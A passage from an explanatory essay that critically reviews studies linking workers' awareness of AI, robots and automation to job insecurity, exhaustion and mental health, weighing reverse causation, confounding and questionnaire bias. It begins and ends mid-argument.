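The order of the steps is also open to question. Wu places anxiety about AI before job insecurity on theoretical grounds, but accepts that people who already feel insecure about their jobs might become anxious when AI arrives.

### Running the arrows backwards

Zheng and Zhang's chain can also run in reverse. Suppose Ana's exhaustion came first, after a month of covering for a sick colleague. She has no energy for her family and blames her work. She starts making mistakes, which makes her job feel less safe. By the time she watches the software trial, she is ready to believe the firm wants to replace her.

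The published correlations are enough to calculate this reversed path, leaving out the demographic controls. From exhaustion through interference with family and job insecurity to AI awareness, it is

$$0.727 \times 0.374 \times 0.273 \approx 0.07$$

A rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.11, so this path is also clearly different from zero. Researchers who started with the opposite theory could have reported this result as support for it.

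The original path is somewhat larger, at about 0.11 when calculated in the same way, but the size of an indirect effect can't show which direction is right. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) demonstrate this in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* with an invented example of three variables. In the model they assume to be true, the indirect effect is 0.04. Reversing the arrow between the mediator and the outcome raises it to 0.65. Both models reproduce the same three correlations exactly, so they fit the data equally well, but the one with the larger effect is wrong.

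They count six such models for three variables, one for each possible order. If pairs of variables may also share hidden causes, researchers could estimate 25 models, all with identical fit. Zheng and Zhang's analysis has four main variables and connects every pair, which allows 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders even without hidden causes. Their data can't distinguish between these orders.

There may also be no sequence at all. The six correlations among their four main variables are all between 0.65 and 0.73, with an average of 0.69. Suppose that every one of them were exactly 0.69, simply because some people answer all questions about work more gloomily than others. The same regressions would then give a serial path of

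$$0.69 \times \frac{0.69}{1.69} \times \frac{0.69}{2.38} \approx 0.08$$

whichever order the researchers chose. General gloom could therefore produce a path about three-quarters as large as the one they reported, without AI awareness affecting anything.

Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that their cross-sectional data can't establish causes, so the data can't support their claim that the effect between interference with family and exhaustion runs in one direction. They also discuss earlier research suggesting that each causes the other. A three-wave study they cite, by Demerouti, Bakker and Bulters, found reciprocal relations between work pressure, interference with home life and exhaustion. Ana could be tired because her work intrudes on her family, and find the intrusion harder to bear because she is tired.

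Correlations alone cannot show which order is right. That takes other evidence, such as knowing which change came first or assigning people to a threat at random. If researchers told a randomly chosen half of a firm's clerks about the new software, and those clerks became both less secure and more exhausted, the news would probably have caused both changes. But even this experiment would not show whether the insecurity caused the exhaustion.

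## When does awareness do less harm, or even motivate people?

Ana and a colleague can watch the same software trial and feel differently about it. Ana expects to lose the work she is good at, so she sees the software as an obstacle. Researchers call this a hindrance appraisal. Her colleague makes a challenge appraisal, seeing a chance to gain or grow because she expects to get rid of the dull half of the work.

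Psychologists at first classified some stressors as challenges and others as hindrances, regardless of who faced them. Evidence for this model is mixed. *Challenge, hindrance or threat* (2021), a review of 61 studies with 19,713 people, found that employees can appraise work stressors as challenges, hindrances or threats. Seeing a stressor as a challenge was generally associated with better well-being, attitudes and performance.

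Ding (2021), in *Employees’ challenge-hindrance appraisals toward STARA awareness and competitive productivity*, applied the distinction to STARA in a survey of 190 full-time, non-management employees of American quick-service restaurants. Those who saw more of a challenge in STARA scored higher on competitive productivity, the drive to outperform others or improve on one's own past work. This seemed to be partly because they were more engaged in their jobs.

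Ding's questionnaire has four statements for challenge appraisal and four for hindrance appraisal, and researchers score the two sets separately. One challenge statement is about learning from the job uncertainty that STARA creates, and one hindrance statement is that this uncertainty "will hinder any achievements I might have".

Tan, Gim and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARA fight or flight* that the same person can make both appraisals, so two separate scores are better than one combined score. Ana may expect both to learn about purchasing and to lose her standing with the suppliers. If researchers subtracted one score from the other, she would look the same as someone who had no feelings about the software.

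The correlation between the opportunity and obstacle scores varies a lot between samples. It was −0.46 among hotel employees in Turkey and −0.17 in an online survey in China. Among Tan and colleagues' 224 Chinese hospitality employees, it was about +0.23, as calculated from their other published figures. This positive correlation may mean that people who saw more opportunity also tended to see more of an obstacle, or that some of them agreed with whatever they read.

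None of this measures quite what Brougham and Haar measured. The sample statements are about what the uncertainty will do for a person, not whether technology could take their job. If people with high challenge scores do well, that shows that optimists about technology do well, not that fear of replacement is good for anyone.

### Hotel employees in Turkey

For *The effect of STARA awareness on hotel employees’ turnover intention*, Başer, Büyükbeşe and Ivanov (2024) surveyed staff at three five-star hotels in the Antalya region between November 2022 and January 2023. The hotels used kiosks, chatbots and voice-command systems. The analysis included 301 of the 324 people who responded.

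Besides the two appraisals, the researchers measured work engagement, turnover intention and perceived organisational support, the belief that an employer values one's work and cares about one's well-being. The table gives the estimated total effects of each appraisal, comparing people with the same score on the other.

| | Challenge score | Hindrance score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with engagement | 0.58 | −0.44 |
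| Correlation with turnover intention | −0.45 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with perceived support | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| Total effect on engagement | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| Share of that effect through support | 17% | 33% |
| Total effect on turnover intention | −0.31 | 0.30 |
| Share of that effect through support | 53% | 45% |

The total effects combine a direct path with one through support, as in the mediation studies of exhaustion. For the challenge score and turnover intention, for example, the sum is

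$$-0.145 + 0.309\times(-0.532)\approx -0.31$$

Employees who saw the technology as an opportunity were more engaged and less inclined to leave, while those who saw it as an obstacle were less engaged and more inclined to leave. Part of this may come from how the questions were worded. The challenge score predicted engagement better than the hindrance score did, but the two predicted turnover intention about equally well. Cheerful people may agree more with positive statements, whether about technology or their work. The researchers also used no control variables, so differences in age, rank or department could account for some of the links.

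Başer and colleagues modelled organisational support as depending on how people appraise technology, so they estimated how much less supported people feel when they see it as an obstacle. They conclude that support plays a critical role in reducing fear of technological unemployment, but they didn't test it as a moderator, so their results don't show whether it protects people who already see technology as an obstacle.

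Perceived support and turnover intention were also hard to distinguish in this sample. Their correlation was −0.66, or an estimated −0.85 or so after correcting for measurement error. Employees who want to leave a hotel will rarely describe it as supportive, regardless of their views on robots.

### Career crafting and psychological needs

Career crafting means actively managing one's career by thinking about what one wants from it and acting on the answer. Sun and Li (2026), in *The Impact of STARA Awareness on Employee Career Crafting*, measured it in 312 Chinese employees with statements such as "I deliberately show others what I am good at". They measured the appraisals with Ding's two scales.

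Career crafting correlated at 0.26 with the challenge score and −0.18 with the hindrance score. After controlling for gender, age, education, tenure and the other score, each additional point on challenge was associated with about 0.19 more points on career crafting, and each additional point on hindrance with about 0.13 fewer. The full model explained 10.3% of the variation in career crafting, compared with 2.6% for the demographic variables alone.

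The hindrance result seems to conflict with Haar's later New Zealand survey, in which people who felt more threatened were, if anything, doing more to prepare. But the two may be compatible. People who think a machine could take their job have a reason to look into retraining, while people who think it will block whatever they achieve have a reason not to bother. The STARA scale is closer to measuring the first belief, and the hindrance scale is closer to measuring the second.

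Sun and Li measured everything in one survey, so here too it is unclear what came first. People who already manage their careers carefully have more reason to expect new technology to help them.

Tan and colleagues measured the appraisals first and, four weeks later, the satisfaction of three psychological needs that a well-known theory of motivation treats as basic: autonomy (control over one's actions), competence and relatedness (good relationships with others). Higher challenge scores went with greater satisfaction of all three needs, with coefficients of 0.47 for autonomy and 0.42 for each of the others. Satisfaction of the needs for competence and relatedness predicted competitive productivity, but satisfaction of the need for autonomy didn't.

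The researchers expected hindrance appraisals to frustrate the same needs. They found no clear link with competence or relatedness and a small positive one with autonomy (0.16). They list the autonomy prediction as supported, although the result has the opposite sign. Tan and colleagues suggest that frightened employees start teaching themselves new skills and so feel more in control. That may be right, but a tendency among some people to agree with every statement would produce the same result, and would also explain why the two appraisals rose together in this sample.

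### When fear goes with better work

A harder test is whether people who score high on a measure of threat itself also do better. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Awareness on Employee Creativity* comes close to testing this. It surveyed 264 employees recruited through 20 Chinese hotels, using a four-statement measure of "awareness" that is clearly about threat. Two of the statements begin "I am worried", and the other two express pessimism about the future of the hotel and the industry.

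Employees who worried more described themselves as more creative a month later, with a correlation of 0.28. They also reported more active learning (0.23) and more task crafting (0.24), which means changing their tasks to suit their skills and interests. The researchers argue that worry pushes people to learn and to reshape their work, and that both make them more creative.

A weakness of the study is that employees rated their own creativity, partly with the statement "I'm a creative person". All 25 statements in the study's five scales are worded so that agreeing raises the score, and all ten correlations between those scales are positive. Even worry about robots was slightly higher among employees who felt more in control of their own fate at work (a correlation of 0.16), which one would not expect of frightened people. Ratings of creativity from supervisors or guests would be more convincing.

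Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection or Dependence*, studied the performance of 353 Chinese employees over three surveys. They define AI awareness to include both opportunities and risks, but measured it with Brougham and Haar's statements about replacement. In their account, people who fear replacement start to feel overqualified for what is left of their jobs. They then think harder about how they use AI and also rely on it more, and both are associated with better performance.

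The effects through this chain are tiny. For performance of one's assigned duties, the two routes add up to

$$0.036+0.035=0.071$$

so an employee one point higher on AI awareness would rate their own performance about 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale. It is also an odd benefit, since the first link in the chain is the feeling of being in the wrong job. Employees with doctorates made up over a fifth of the sample, so overqualification may have been unusually common in it.

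Ding (2022), in *Employees' STARA Awareness and Innovative Work Behavioural Intentions*, surveyed 609 American restaurant employees, about half of them managers. Higher STARA awareness was associated with stronger intentions to innovate, and challenge appraisals mediated this relationship. Ding treats awareness as a source of job insecurity, so the measure probably captures perceived threat rather than knowledge of the technology. However, the study measured employees' intentions to innovate, not their actual behaviour.

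*From fear to empowerment* (2025) studied 420 health workers in ten Ghanaian hospitals that had adopted AI. Workers with more AI awareness did more informal learning, and those who did more informal learning reported better well-being at work. The link between awareness and informal learning was stronger among people who were keener to learn in general. The study describes awareness as how workers perceive AI's integration into their jobs and careers. That description could fit a nurse who knows the new system well as easily as one who fears it, so the result is weak evidence that fear improves well-being.

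Of these four studies, only the Ghanaian one measured well-being. This matters because people can work harder when they are strained as well as when they are motivated. If Ana works longer hours because she feels insecure, as in Zheng and Zhang's account of exhaustion, her manager might rate her as more proactive while she is sleeping badly.

### How the employer behaves

Lingmont and Alexiou tested whether an authoritarian culture, where decisions come from the top and employees have little say, makes the fear worse. One of their statements describes senior managers who believe they must have nearly total control over subordinates. The outcome they measured was job insecurity, so any effect on well-being would have to be inferred.

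Their analysis includes an interaction between STARA awareness and culture. For employees with typical expectations of retraining, the result is approximately

$$\text{slope}=0.50+0.16\,C$$

where $C$ is how many points more authoritarian than average a person rates their workplace. The slope is the rise in insecurity, on a five-point scale, that goes with one extra point of STARA awareness. In a less authoritarian workplace ($C=-0.94$) it is about 0.35, and in a more authoritarian one ($C=0.90$) it is about 0.64. The link is nearly twice as strong in the second workplace, but it doesn't disappear in the first.

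Culture mattered more in its own right than as a moderator. Among people with equal STARA awareness, those with more authoritarian employers felt less secure (a $\beta$ of 0.39). The interaction between culture and awareness had a $\beta$ of 0.18, and the two interactions tested raised the variation explained only from 54.0% to 56.3%. Employees also rated the culture themselves, and someone who expects to lose their job may well judge their bosses more harshly.

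The other interaction, with expected retraining, was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. After controls, people who expected retraining felt slightly less insecure ($\beta$ = −0.15), but the difference was about the same whether they dismissed the threat or feared it. Expected retraining therefore didn't act as a buffer in this sample.

That is limited evidence against retraining, because the questions were about what people expected their employer to offer if STARA replaced tasks or employees, not about courses they had taken. Most respondents were also hopeful, averaging 3.81 out of 5, which left fewer pessimists to compare them with.

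Using AI at work doesn't seem to reassure people by itself. In four waves of nationally representative Gallup surveys of American employees from 2023 to early 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*). The exception was employees who worked under well-structured management practices. Similarly, in a smaller study, Zhao and colleagues found that the link between AI awareness and feeling overqualified was stronger among people who worked closely with AI.

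Good management may calm the frequent users. But well-run firms may also be less likely to cut jobs, so their employees may be calmer because they have less to fear. Frequent users may likewise hold the jobs that AI can do best.

### Confidence and personality

Self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to do what a situation requires, and resilience is the ability to recover from setbacks. Hur and Shin (2024), in *Service employees’ STARA awareness and proactive service performance*, tested both as moderators among 301 frontline staff in shops, restaurants, hotels, banks and similar businesses in South Korea. In this study, awareness meant thinking that STARA could take one's job.

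Employees with higher awareness reported less autonomy, and those with less autonomy later reported less proactive service, such as acting before a customer asks. The link between awareness and lower autonomy was weaker among employees with high self-efficacy. Resilience alone made no significant difference.

The researchers also looked at the two resources together and found that awareness went with lower autonomy only among people low in both. If this holds, either resource is enough to protect someone. However, the three-way interaction was only marginally significant, and such interactions are hard to estimate with 301 people because few of them fall into each combination. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

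Self-efficacy fits appraisal theory well because it is close to people's judgement of whether they can cope, which the STARA scale does not measure. A related trait is locus of control, which is internal when people believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions and external when they attribute it to luck or other people. In the hotel creativity study, a one-point rise in worry was associated with 0.32 points more active learning among employees with a more internal locus. Among those with a more external locus, the figure was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

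The pattern for task crafting was almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.05. A general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't easily explain a gap like this, so the gap is better evidence that fear can motivate people than the simple correlations are. It also suggests that any such benefit goes mostly to people who already feel in control.

People often assume that neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions easily, makes the fear more harmful. Priyadarshi and Premchandran (2021), in *Insecurity and turnover as robots take charge*, measured it in 379 employees of Indian outsourcing firms. The firms were adopting robotic process automation, software that does routine office tasks like Ana's. Employees who were more neurotic or more uncertain about the changes felt less secure, and less secure employees were more inclined to quit.

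In this study, neuroticism predicted insecurity, and the moderator was employees' commitment to automation, which changed how much insecurity mattered. So the study doesn't show that automation hurts neurotic people more, but it fits the suspicion that a general tendency to worry explains some of the links with poor well-being.

### What employers can do about it

Nearly all these articles end with advice to managers. Most of it is reasonable, but their studies tested little of it. Hur and Shin recommend training, social support and giving service staff a say in decisions about STARA, none of which their survey measured. The results on authoritarian culture fit the advice about participation, although nobody's say in decisions changed during that study.

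The case for honest communication is mainly theoretical. Lingmont and Alexiou describe how employees who hear little about a coming change look for information themselves and pass on rumours, often about the worst case. This can happen even if managers have no plans. Informing employees early should therefore help when their fears are exaggerated.

When people's fears are accurate, an employer's honesty may make them feel worse for a while. If Ana's employer has decided to halve the invoice team, telling her will probably make her more anxious this month, but it also gives her longer to find another job. If researchers measured only her anxiety, they would conclude that the announcement had failed.

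Training could teach Ana to use the invoice software, or it could prepare her for a different job, such as purchasing. Başer and colleagues recommend training to familiarise staff with the technology and show them its benefits. But they also cite research in which support for technological participation and literacy was not enough to manage the stress. That seems plausible for people whose problem is losing their job rather than lacking skill with the software.

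Some recommendations would help employers more than employees. The hotel creativity study suggests recruiting people with an internal locus of control, which might give a hotel more adaptable staff without easing anyone's worries. Sun and Li advise firms to survey their employees and separate those who see the technology as a challenge from those who see it as a threat. But with correlations of 0.26 and −0.18, the scores are a poor guide to what any one employee will do, and employees who suspect the results will affect their jobs have good reason to answer more positively than they feel.

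In a master's thesis, Van Ingen (2026) tested a short online course that taught employees to adjust their own jobs as AI changed them. The course had no direct effect on how much employees sought resources or on their adaptive, proactive or innovative behaviour. However, trainees who managed their job demands better and improved the fit between their tasks and AI became more proactive and innovative afterwards. How well the course worked also depended on leaders' support for AI.

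Van Ingen concludes that such a course can partly equip employees to cope. The indirect result is weaker evidence than a direct one, because keen employees might apply the lessons and also become more proactive for reasons unrelated to the course. The outcomes were also behavioural, so they don't show that the course would relieve anxiety or exhaustion.

Researchers could test any of these remedies directly by assigning it at random and measuring well-being before the technology arrives and again some months later. Firms often introduce software one department at a time, which makes such a test easier to run. They could draw lots to decide which departments get the training, the consultation or the early announcement first, and compare them with the departments still waiting.

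## Does fear of automation cause poor well-being?

Fear of automation may cause poor well-being, but the modest correlations that researchers have found could also have other explanations. Low mood may make workers expect the worst from new technology. A dull job may cause both the fear and the low mood, because dull work is depressing and also easy to automate. Workers may also report more fear and lower mood because they were in a bad temper when they filled in the questionnaire.

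### Mood, bad jobs and questionnaires

Reverse causation would mean that poor well-being causes fear of automation, as when an anxious person worries about technology along with everything else. Blasco, Rochut and Rouland (2024) warn in *Displaced or depressed?* that workers in poor mental health may have a biased view of their jobs and so report features that make those jobs look automatable.

The job itself is the obvious possible confounder, meaning a factor that affects both fear of automation and well-being. Blasco and colleagues found that French workers in automatable jobs also faced more physical risks, more unpredictable hours and poorer management than other workers, and had already reported worse health three years earlier. Any of these could lower someone's mood even without the threat of automation. Brougham and Haar did not control for how repetitive or badly managed the work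 was.

Common-method bias comes from the questionnaire, for example when someone answers every question gloomily. Brougham and Haar checked for it with Harman's one-factor test, in which researchers put all the statements in a survey into one factor analysis. If the largest factor accounts for most of the variation, a single habit of answering may explain all the results. The survey passed the test, because the analysis produced seven factors and the largest accounted for less than 30% of the variation.

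But a bias can pass this test and still be large enough to explain their main result. Suppose general gloominess accounts for 20% of the variation in the answers to every statement. Any two statements from different scales would then correlate at 0.20 for that reason alone. Scores that average several statements contain less random noise, so they correlate more strongly than single statements do. Using the average correlations within the STARA scale (0.59) and the depression scale (0.86), the two scores would correlate at

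$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{\frac{1+3\times0.59}{4}\times\frac{1+2\times0.86}{3}}}\approx 0.25$$

This is the entire link that Brougham and Haar reported between STARA awareness and depressed mood. The largest factor would account for about 27% of the variation across the 30 statements in their seven scales, so the survey would still pass.

The low correlation between STARA awareness and job insecurity (0.11) is better evidence against gloomy answering. That much gloominess should have raised the correlation to about 0.28, the top of its 95% interval. Gloomy answering therefore probably doesn't explain everything in the first study, but this argument doesn't apply to later samples in which the two scores were closely related.

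### Following the same people

Asking about fear in January and anxiety in June is not enough on its own to show which one causes the other. Suppose fear and anxiety correlate at 0.25 in January, and January anxiety correlates at 0.6 with June anxiety because anxious people tend to stay anxious. January fear would then correlate with June anxiety at 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, even if fear had no effect on anxiety.

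A better design measures both variables both times and estimates two equations:

$$\text{anxiety}_2 = a\,\text{anxiety}_1 + b\,\text{fear}_1$$

$$\text{fear}_2 = c\,\text{fear}_1 + d\,\text{anxiety}_1$$

If $b$ is above zero, people who were more afraid became more anxious than their earlier anxiety would predict. If $d$ is above zero, anxious people became more afraid, and both can be true at once. Even this design can't rule out the influence of something that changes between the surveys, such as a new manager who makes Ana both anxious and pessimistic.

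*The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close to this design within a working day. For ten days, 118 engineers at a large Indian car manufacturer answered three short questionnaires a day. Before work they rated their mood. Around midday they reported how much robots had automated or assisted their work that day and how insecure they felt about their jobs. At the end of work they reported burnout, with statements such as "Today, I felt burned out from my work."

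The researchers compared each engineer's days with that engineer's own average, so a permanently gloomy temperament or unpleasant job can't explain the day-to-day changes. On days when engineers were one point more insecure than usual at midday, they reported 0.18 points more burnout in the evening, on a scale from 1 to 7. The estimate adjusts for morning mood and the previous day's burnout.

The same data also support reverse causation. When engineers' morning mood was one point more negative than usual, they were 0.27 points more insecure by midday. Yam and colleagues included mood only as a control variable, but this result is as relevant as the one they set out to test. Over a few hours, a bad mood seems to make people more insecure, and insecurity seems to make them more exhausted.

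The diary study cannot show whether months of fear do lasting damage. Feeling burned out "today" is closer to being tired than to the long-lasting condition that most burnout researchers study. A late-morning argument with a manager could also raise both midday insecurity and evening burnout, without the insecurity causing the burnout. Yam and colleagues replicated their core results in a multi-wave survey at a Taiwanese firm, so the results are less likely to be peculiar to the Indian company.

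Evidence about longer periods comes from research on ordinary job insecurity. Lee and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Dekker and Schaufeli in which workers who were unsure about their jobs reported lower well-being than colleagues who were certain to be dismissed. This suggests that losing a job isn't the only source of distress. Lee and colleagues suggest that the workers facing certain dismissal could at least start looking for other work, while the insecure workers didn't know what to do. They call the study a field experiment, but researchers presumably didn't decide who lost their job, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

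Lee and colleagues also cite research that followed the same employees over time and found that insecurity and opinions of the employer's communication were related in both directions, with rumours explaining the connection. For instance, staff who already feel insecure may find their employer's messages less convincing.

Some employees may also fear automation because they can see that their employer is about to cut jobs, and the approaching job loss might explain both their fear and their low mood. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, used official records to follow Finnish employees after a 2018 survey. Those who had feared that technology would replace their work were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, start studying or leave employment between 2019 and 2023. The one exception was that they were more likely to be unemployed in 2020,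 the first year of the pandemic.

This weakens the idea that the fear is mostly accurate foresight, at least in Finland. But only about 300 respondents reported the fear, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The records cover jobs and earnings, so they don't show whether the fearful employees later felt worse.

### Experiments with news about robots

An experiment can remove all three rival explanations by letting chance decide who faces a threat. Yam and colleagues ran two of these. In the first, they asked students at a Singaporean university to recruit a working parent, and 343 parents took part. Their average age was 51. The researchers randomly gave each parent one of three articles:

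- one about the role of robots in business;
- one about advanced robots that didn't mention business;
- one about work culture that had nothing to do with robots.

The parents then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel insecure about the future of my job." Those who had read about robots in business averaged 3.64, compared with 3.12 in each of the other groups, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The article about robots in general had no effect, so the added insecurity came specifically from the thought of robots at work.

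People who have just read about robots replacing staff may guess why they are being asked about job insecurity and answer accordingly, so the researchers added a measure with a less obvious purpose. In what looked like a separate study of consumer preferences, the parents chose one of five online services to answer questions about. Thirty-six people who had read about robots in business chose careers, compared with 19 in each of the other groups. This result is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, although someone can be curious about careers without feeling threatened.

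The second experiment tested self-affirmation, an exercise in which people reflect on what matters to them. The theory is that people who remember their worth outside a threatening situation will find it less threatening. Yam and colleagues recruited 400 full-time employees online and randomly gave them either the article about robots in business or an unrelated one. (They describe the unrelated article as the same one they used in Singapore, but call it a travel article here and a work culture article there.)

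All participants then ranked 11 values and characteristics, such as a sense of humour and relations with friends and family. Half wrote a couple of sentences about why their top choice mattered to them, while the other half wrote about why their eighth choice might matter to the average college student. The table shows how insecure each group felt about their jobs afterwards.

| Writing task | Robot article | Unrelated article | Difference |
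|---|---|---|---|
| Own most important value | 3.31 | 2.83 | 0.48 |
| A value for the average student | 4.24 | 3.02 | 1.22 |

The robot article raised insecurity by 1.22 points among people who hadn't done the self-affirmation exercise and by 0.48 among those who had. The difference is 0.74, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.4, so the exercise may have removed anywhere from hardly any of the article's effect to nearly all of it.

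Yam and colleagues strongly encourage employers to use self-affirmation, which they call costless. That recommendation goes well beyond this result. They measured insecurity a few minutes after participants read the article, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the exercise would reduce burnout. The exercise also doesn't reduce the risk of being replaced. If Ana's employer really is about to replace her, she needs time and training more than self-affirmation.

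The two experiments show that information about robots at work can make people feel less secure, but neither measured anxiety, depressed mood or any other aspect of well-being, so they don't show that the insecurity harms anyone. The effect may be weaker for software like Ana's, because people in the researchers' pilot studies generally considered algorithms less threatening than physical robots.

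### Studies of automation exposure

Economists have mostly studied this question by comparing the health of people whose work is more or less exposed to automation, without measuring fear. They often take their exposure figures from outside the survey, such as the number of robots an industry has bought. Mood can't affect these figures the way it can affect a worker's answers about the future.

Blasco and colleagues studied 13,544 French employees who took part in national surveys of working conditions in 2013 and 2016. They counted a job as automatable if it was repetitive, had a constrained pace and left the worker little freedom over tasks. About 19% of workers had such jobs, including 59% of checkout assistants but fewer than 1% of teachers. The surveys used a structured psychiatric interview that applies diagnostic criteria for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. Respondents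 completed it themselves, but it is much closer to a clinical assessment than the mood scales in most STARA research.

The researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of having an automatable job from characteristics such as age, income, occupation and past health, then compared people with similar probabilities who did and didn't have such jobs. The table shows how the gap in the share of people with either disorder changed as the researchers matched on more characteristics.

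| Characteristics that researchers matched | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 |
| Personal characteristics and job attributes | 6.9 |
| The same, plus health history | 6.9 |
| Personal characteristics, job attributes and working conditions | 5.4 |
| All of the above | 3.2 |

Nearly 60% of the original gap disappeared, so much of the link between automatable work and poor mental health comes from the kinds of people and jobs involved. The remaining 3.2 points still matter. Since 15.8% of workers in automatable jobs had one of the disorders, the rate among comparable workers would be about 12.6%, which makes the rate in automatable jobs about a quarter higher. (Blasco and colleagues give the increase as 20%, because they divide by 15.8 instead of 12.6.)

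Fear may explain part of the remaining gap. People in automatable jobs were more likely to fear losing their job within a year, by more than 10 percentage points in the private sector but less than 2 in the public sector, where dismissal is rare. They were also more likely to fear an unwanted move within their workplace and to expect to need different skills. When the researchers also matched people on these fears and expectations, the gap fell by 22%, from 3.2 to 2.5 points.

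So most of the gap remained among people who were equally afraid. The 22% could overstate the role of fear, because depression can make people more fearful. It could also understate that role, because a few survey questions measure fear imperfectly, and none of these fears was specifically about machines.

Management made a larger difference. The gap was 7.7 points among workers whose managers ignored or didn't help them, or who got too little recognition, and 1.2 points among the rest. The gap also shrank to 1.7 points when the researchers counted only jobs that Frey and Osborne had given at least a 10% probability of computerisation. If fear of machines were the main cause, the gap should have grown once the researchers excluded jobs that machines were unlikely to take. These results better fit the explanation that repetitive, badly managed work is bad for people whether or not a machine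 could do it.

To address reverse causation, Blasco and colleagues repeated the analysis using ratings of how routine whole occupations are, which an individual's mood can't influence. They found a similar gap of 3.0 points for occupations more routine than average. But they had no measure of the two disorders in 2013, so they couldn't check who was already ill. They also accept that people may choose or end up in certain workplaces for reasons the surveys didn't record.

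Tracking the same people over time can rule out some other explanations for the link between fear of automation and poor well-being. In *People versus Machines*, Lordan and Stringer (2022) used an Australian survey that follows the same people over the years. Their method, individual fixed effects, removes differences between people that don't change, such as a lifelong tendency to worry. Automatable work was associated with slightly worse mental health and life satisfaction in some industries, particularly those at higher risk of automation, such as manufacturing. They also found that people adapted after a year in the job. A fear that grew as machines improved might not fade that way, though people may get used to a threat that doesn't materialise.

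Research on industrial robots gives conflicting results. *Are they coming for us?* combined a long-running German survey with the number of robots in 14 manufacturing sectors from 2002 to 2018. Workers' mental health worsened as robot use rose, mainly because they worried more about job security and felt less sense of achievement. The study used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects workers' mental health only by changing how many robots their industry uses. This helps rule out the possibility that an industry's troubles both lead it to buy robots and harm its workers' mental health.

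Yet a 2022 study by Gihleb and colleagues, which Blasco and colleagues describe, found no harm to the mental health of German workers, though it did find more mental health problems in the parts of the United States with more robots. Osea Giuntella, one of the researchers, told HealthDay in *Are Workplace Robots Bringing Mental Harm to U.S. Workers?* (2022) that Americans see robots as a threat to their jobs because their labour market protects them less. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why two studies of German workers disagree.

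The same research team found a clear benefit for physical health. Injury rates fell as firms adopted robots, and manufacturing accounted for the decline, according to ScienceNews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers*. Robots often take over the heaviest and most dangerous tasks.

Other studies of robots also have mixed results. Blasco and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Patel and colleagues, which found worse physical and mental health in American counties with a higher risk of automation and focused on job insecurity as the reason. County averages can't show whether the worried people were the ones in poor health. Other American researchers linked robots to more deaths from drug overdoses, while Gunadi and Ryu (2021) linked them to better health among low-skilled workers. In Europe, Antón and colleagues (2022) found that robots were associated with more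 intense work and more work-related stress and anxiety.

Studies of AI are newer, and their results are also mixed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used a 2018 Chinese survey and found better mental health among workers exposed to AI, especially low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. Exposed workers also worked more overtime but had better working environments. The data came from a single year, so the result may reflect healthier firms adopting AI sooner.

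*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026), a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found a weak link in the opposite direction. People with more exposure to AI systems, automated tracking and algorithms that allocate work had slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. The researchers expected exposure to lower both by making employees feel threatened, but their model explained almost none of the differences in how threatened employees felt.

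In Finland, Bryson and colleagues found that people who used AI in their work were more satisfied with their jobs, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The difference fell to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, once the researchers controlled for differences in workers and jobs. AI users were still somewhat more engaged in their work. The survey dates from 2023, when 71% of Finnish employees said their workplace used no AI, so it describes an early stage of adoption.

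Most of the other evidence is even older. The French, Chinese and German surveys all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the research concerns factory robots. This evidence helps us understand how automation can affect people, but we can't infer from it how large the effects are now for office workers like Ana.

### Why exposure and fear can give different answers

Yam and colleagues' diary shows how technology can frighten people and still make their day easier. On days when engineers reported one point more help from robots than usual, they felt 0.22 points more insecure, and each point of insecurity went with 0.18 points more burnout. But robot use also had a direct link with lower burnout (−0.12). The overall association is

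$$-0.12 + 0.22\times0.18\approx -0.08$$

Engineers were slightly less burned out on days with more robots, even though they felt less secure. A study would need to measure robot use, insecurity and burnout together to detect both effects. If the robots had removed fewer tiring tasks, or if the company had been cutting jobs, burnout could have been higher on those days instead. Such differences may explain why studies of exposure in different countries and industries disagree.

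The engineers reported more robot use on days when they had arrived at work in a better mood, so their reports may depend on mood. That could exaggerate the benefit.

People can also fear automation without being exposed to it. In the Finnish survey, 5.4% of employees at workplaces without AI expected technology to replace their work soon. Employees with this fear were less satisfied with their jobs whether or not their workplace used AI. The parents in Singapore felt less secure after only reading an article.

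Actual job losses may not be necessary for insecurity either. Yam and colleagues compared 185 American metropolitan areas and found more internet searches for recruitment sites in areas with more robots ($\beta$ = 0.23), but no link between robots and unemployment. They treat the searches as a sign of insecurity, but people also visit these sites to find a better job, and the data stop in 2015.

Evidence that robots harm mental health does not prove that fear causes the harm. Even a perfect instrumental variable for robots would show only the combined effect of everything robots change, including injuries, boredom, pay and the pace of work. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would need something that changes people's expectations without changing their daily work. News about robots does this, so an experiment like the one in Singapore would be very useful if it also measured well-being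 over several weeks.

### Which causal claims survive

The best-supported causal claim is that hearing about robots in the workplace makes people feel less secure in their jobs, at least for a few minutes. Participants in both experiments were randomly assigned an article to read, so their prior mood or the quality of their jobs can't explain the difference.

The claim that this insecurity then makes people feel worse is reasonable but less secure. It rests on the diary, the comparison with dismissed workers and the German research on robots, each of which has other possible explanations. The effect may also be small. In the second experiment, the robot article raised insecurity by 0.82 points on average. If each point of insecurity really causes 0.18 points of burnout, as the diary would suggest, the article would add about

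$$0.82\times0.18\approx 0.15$$

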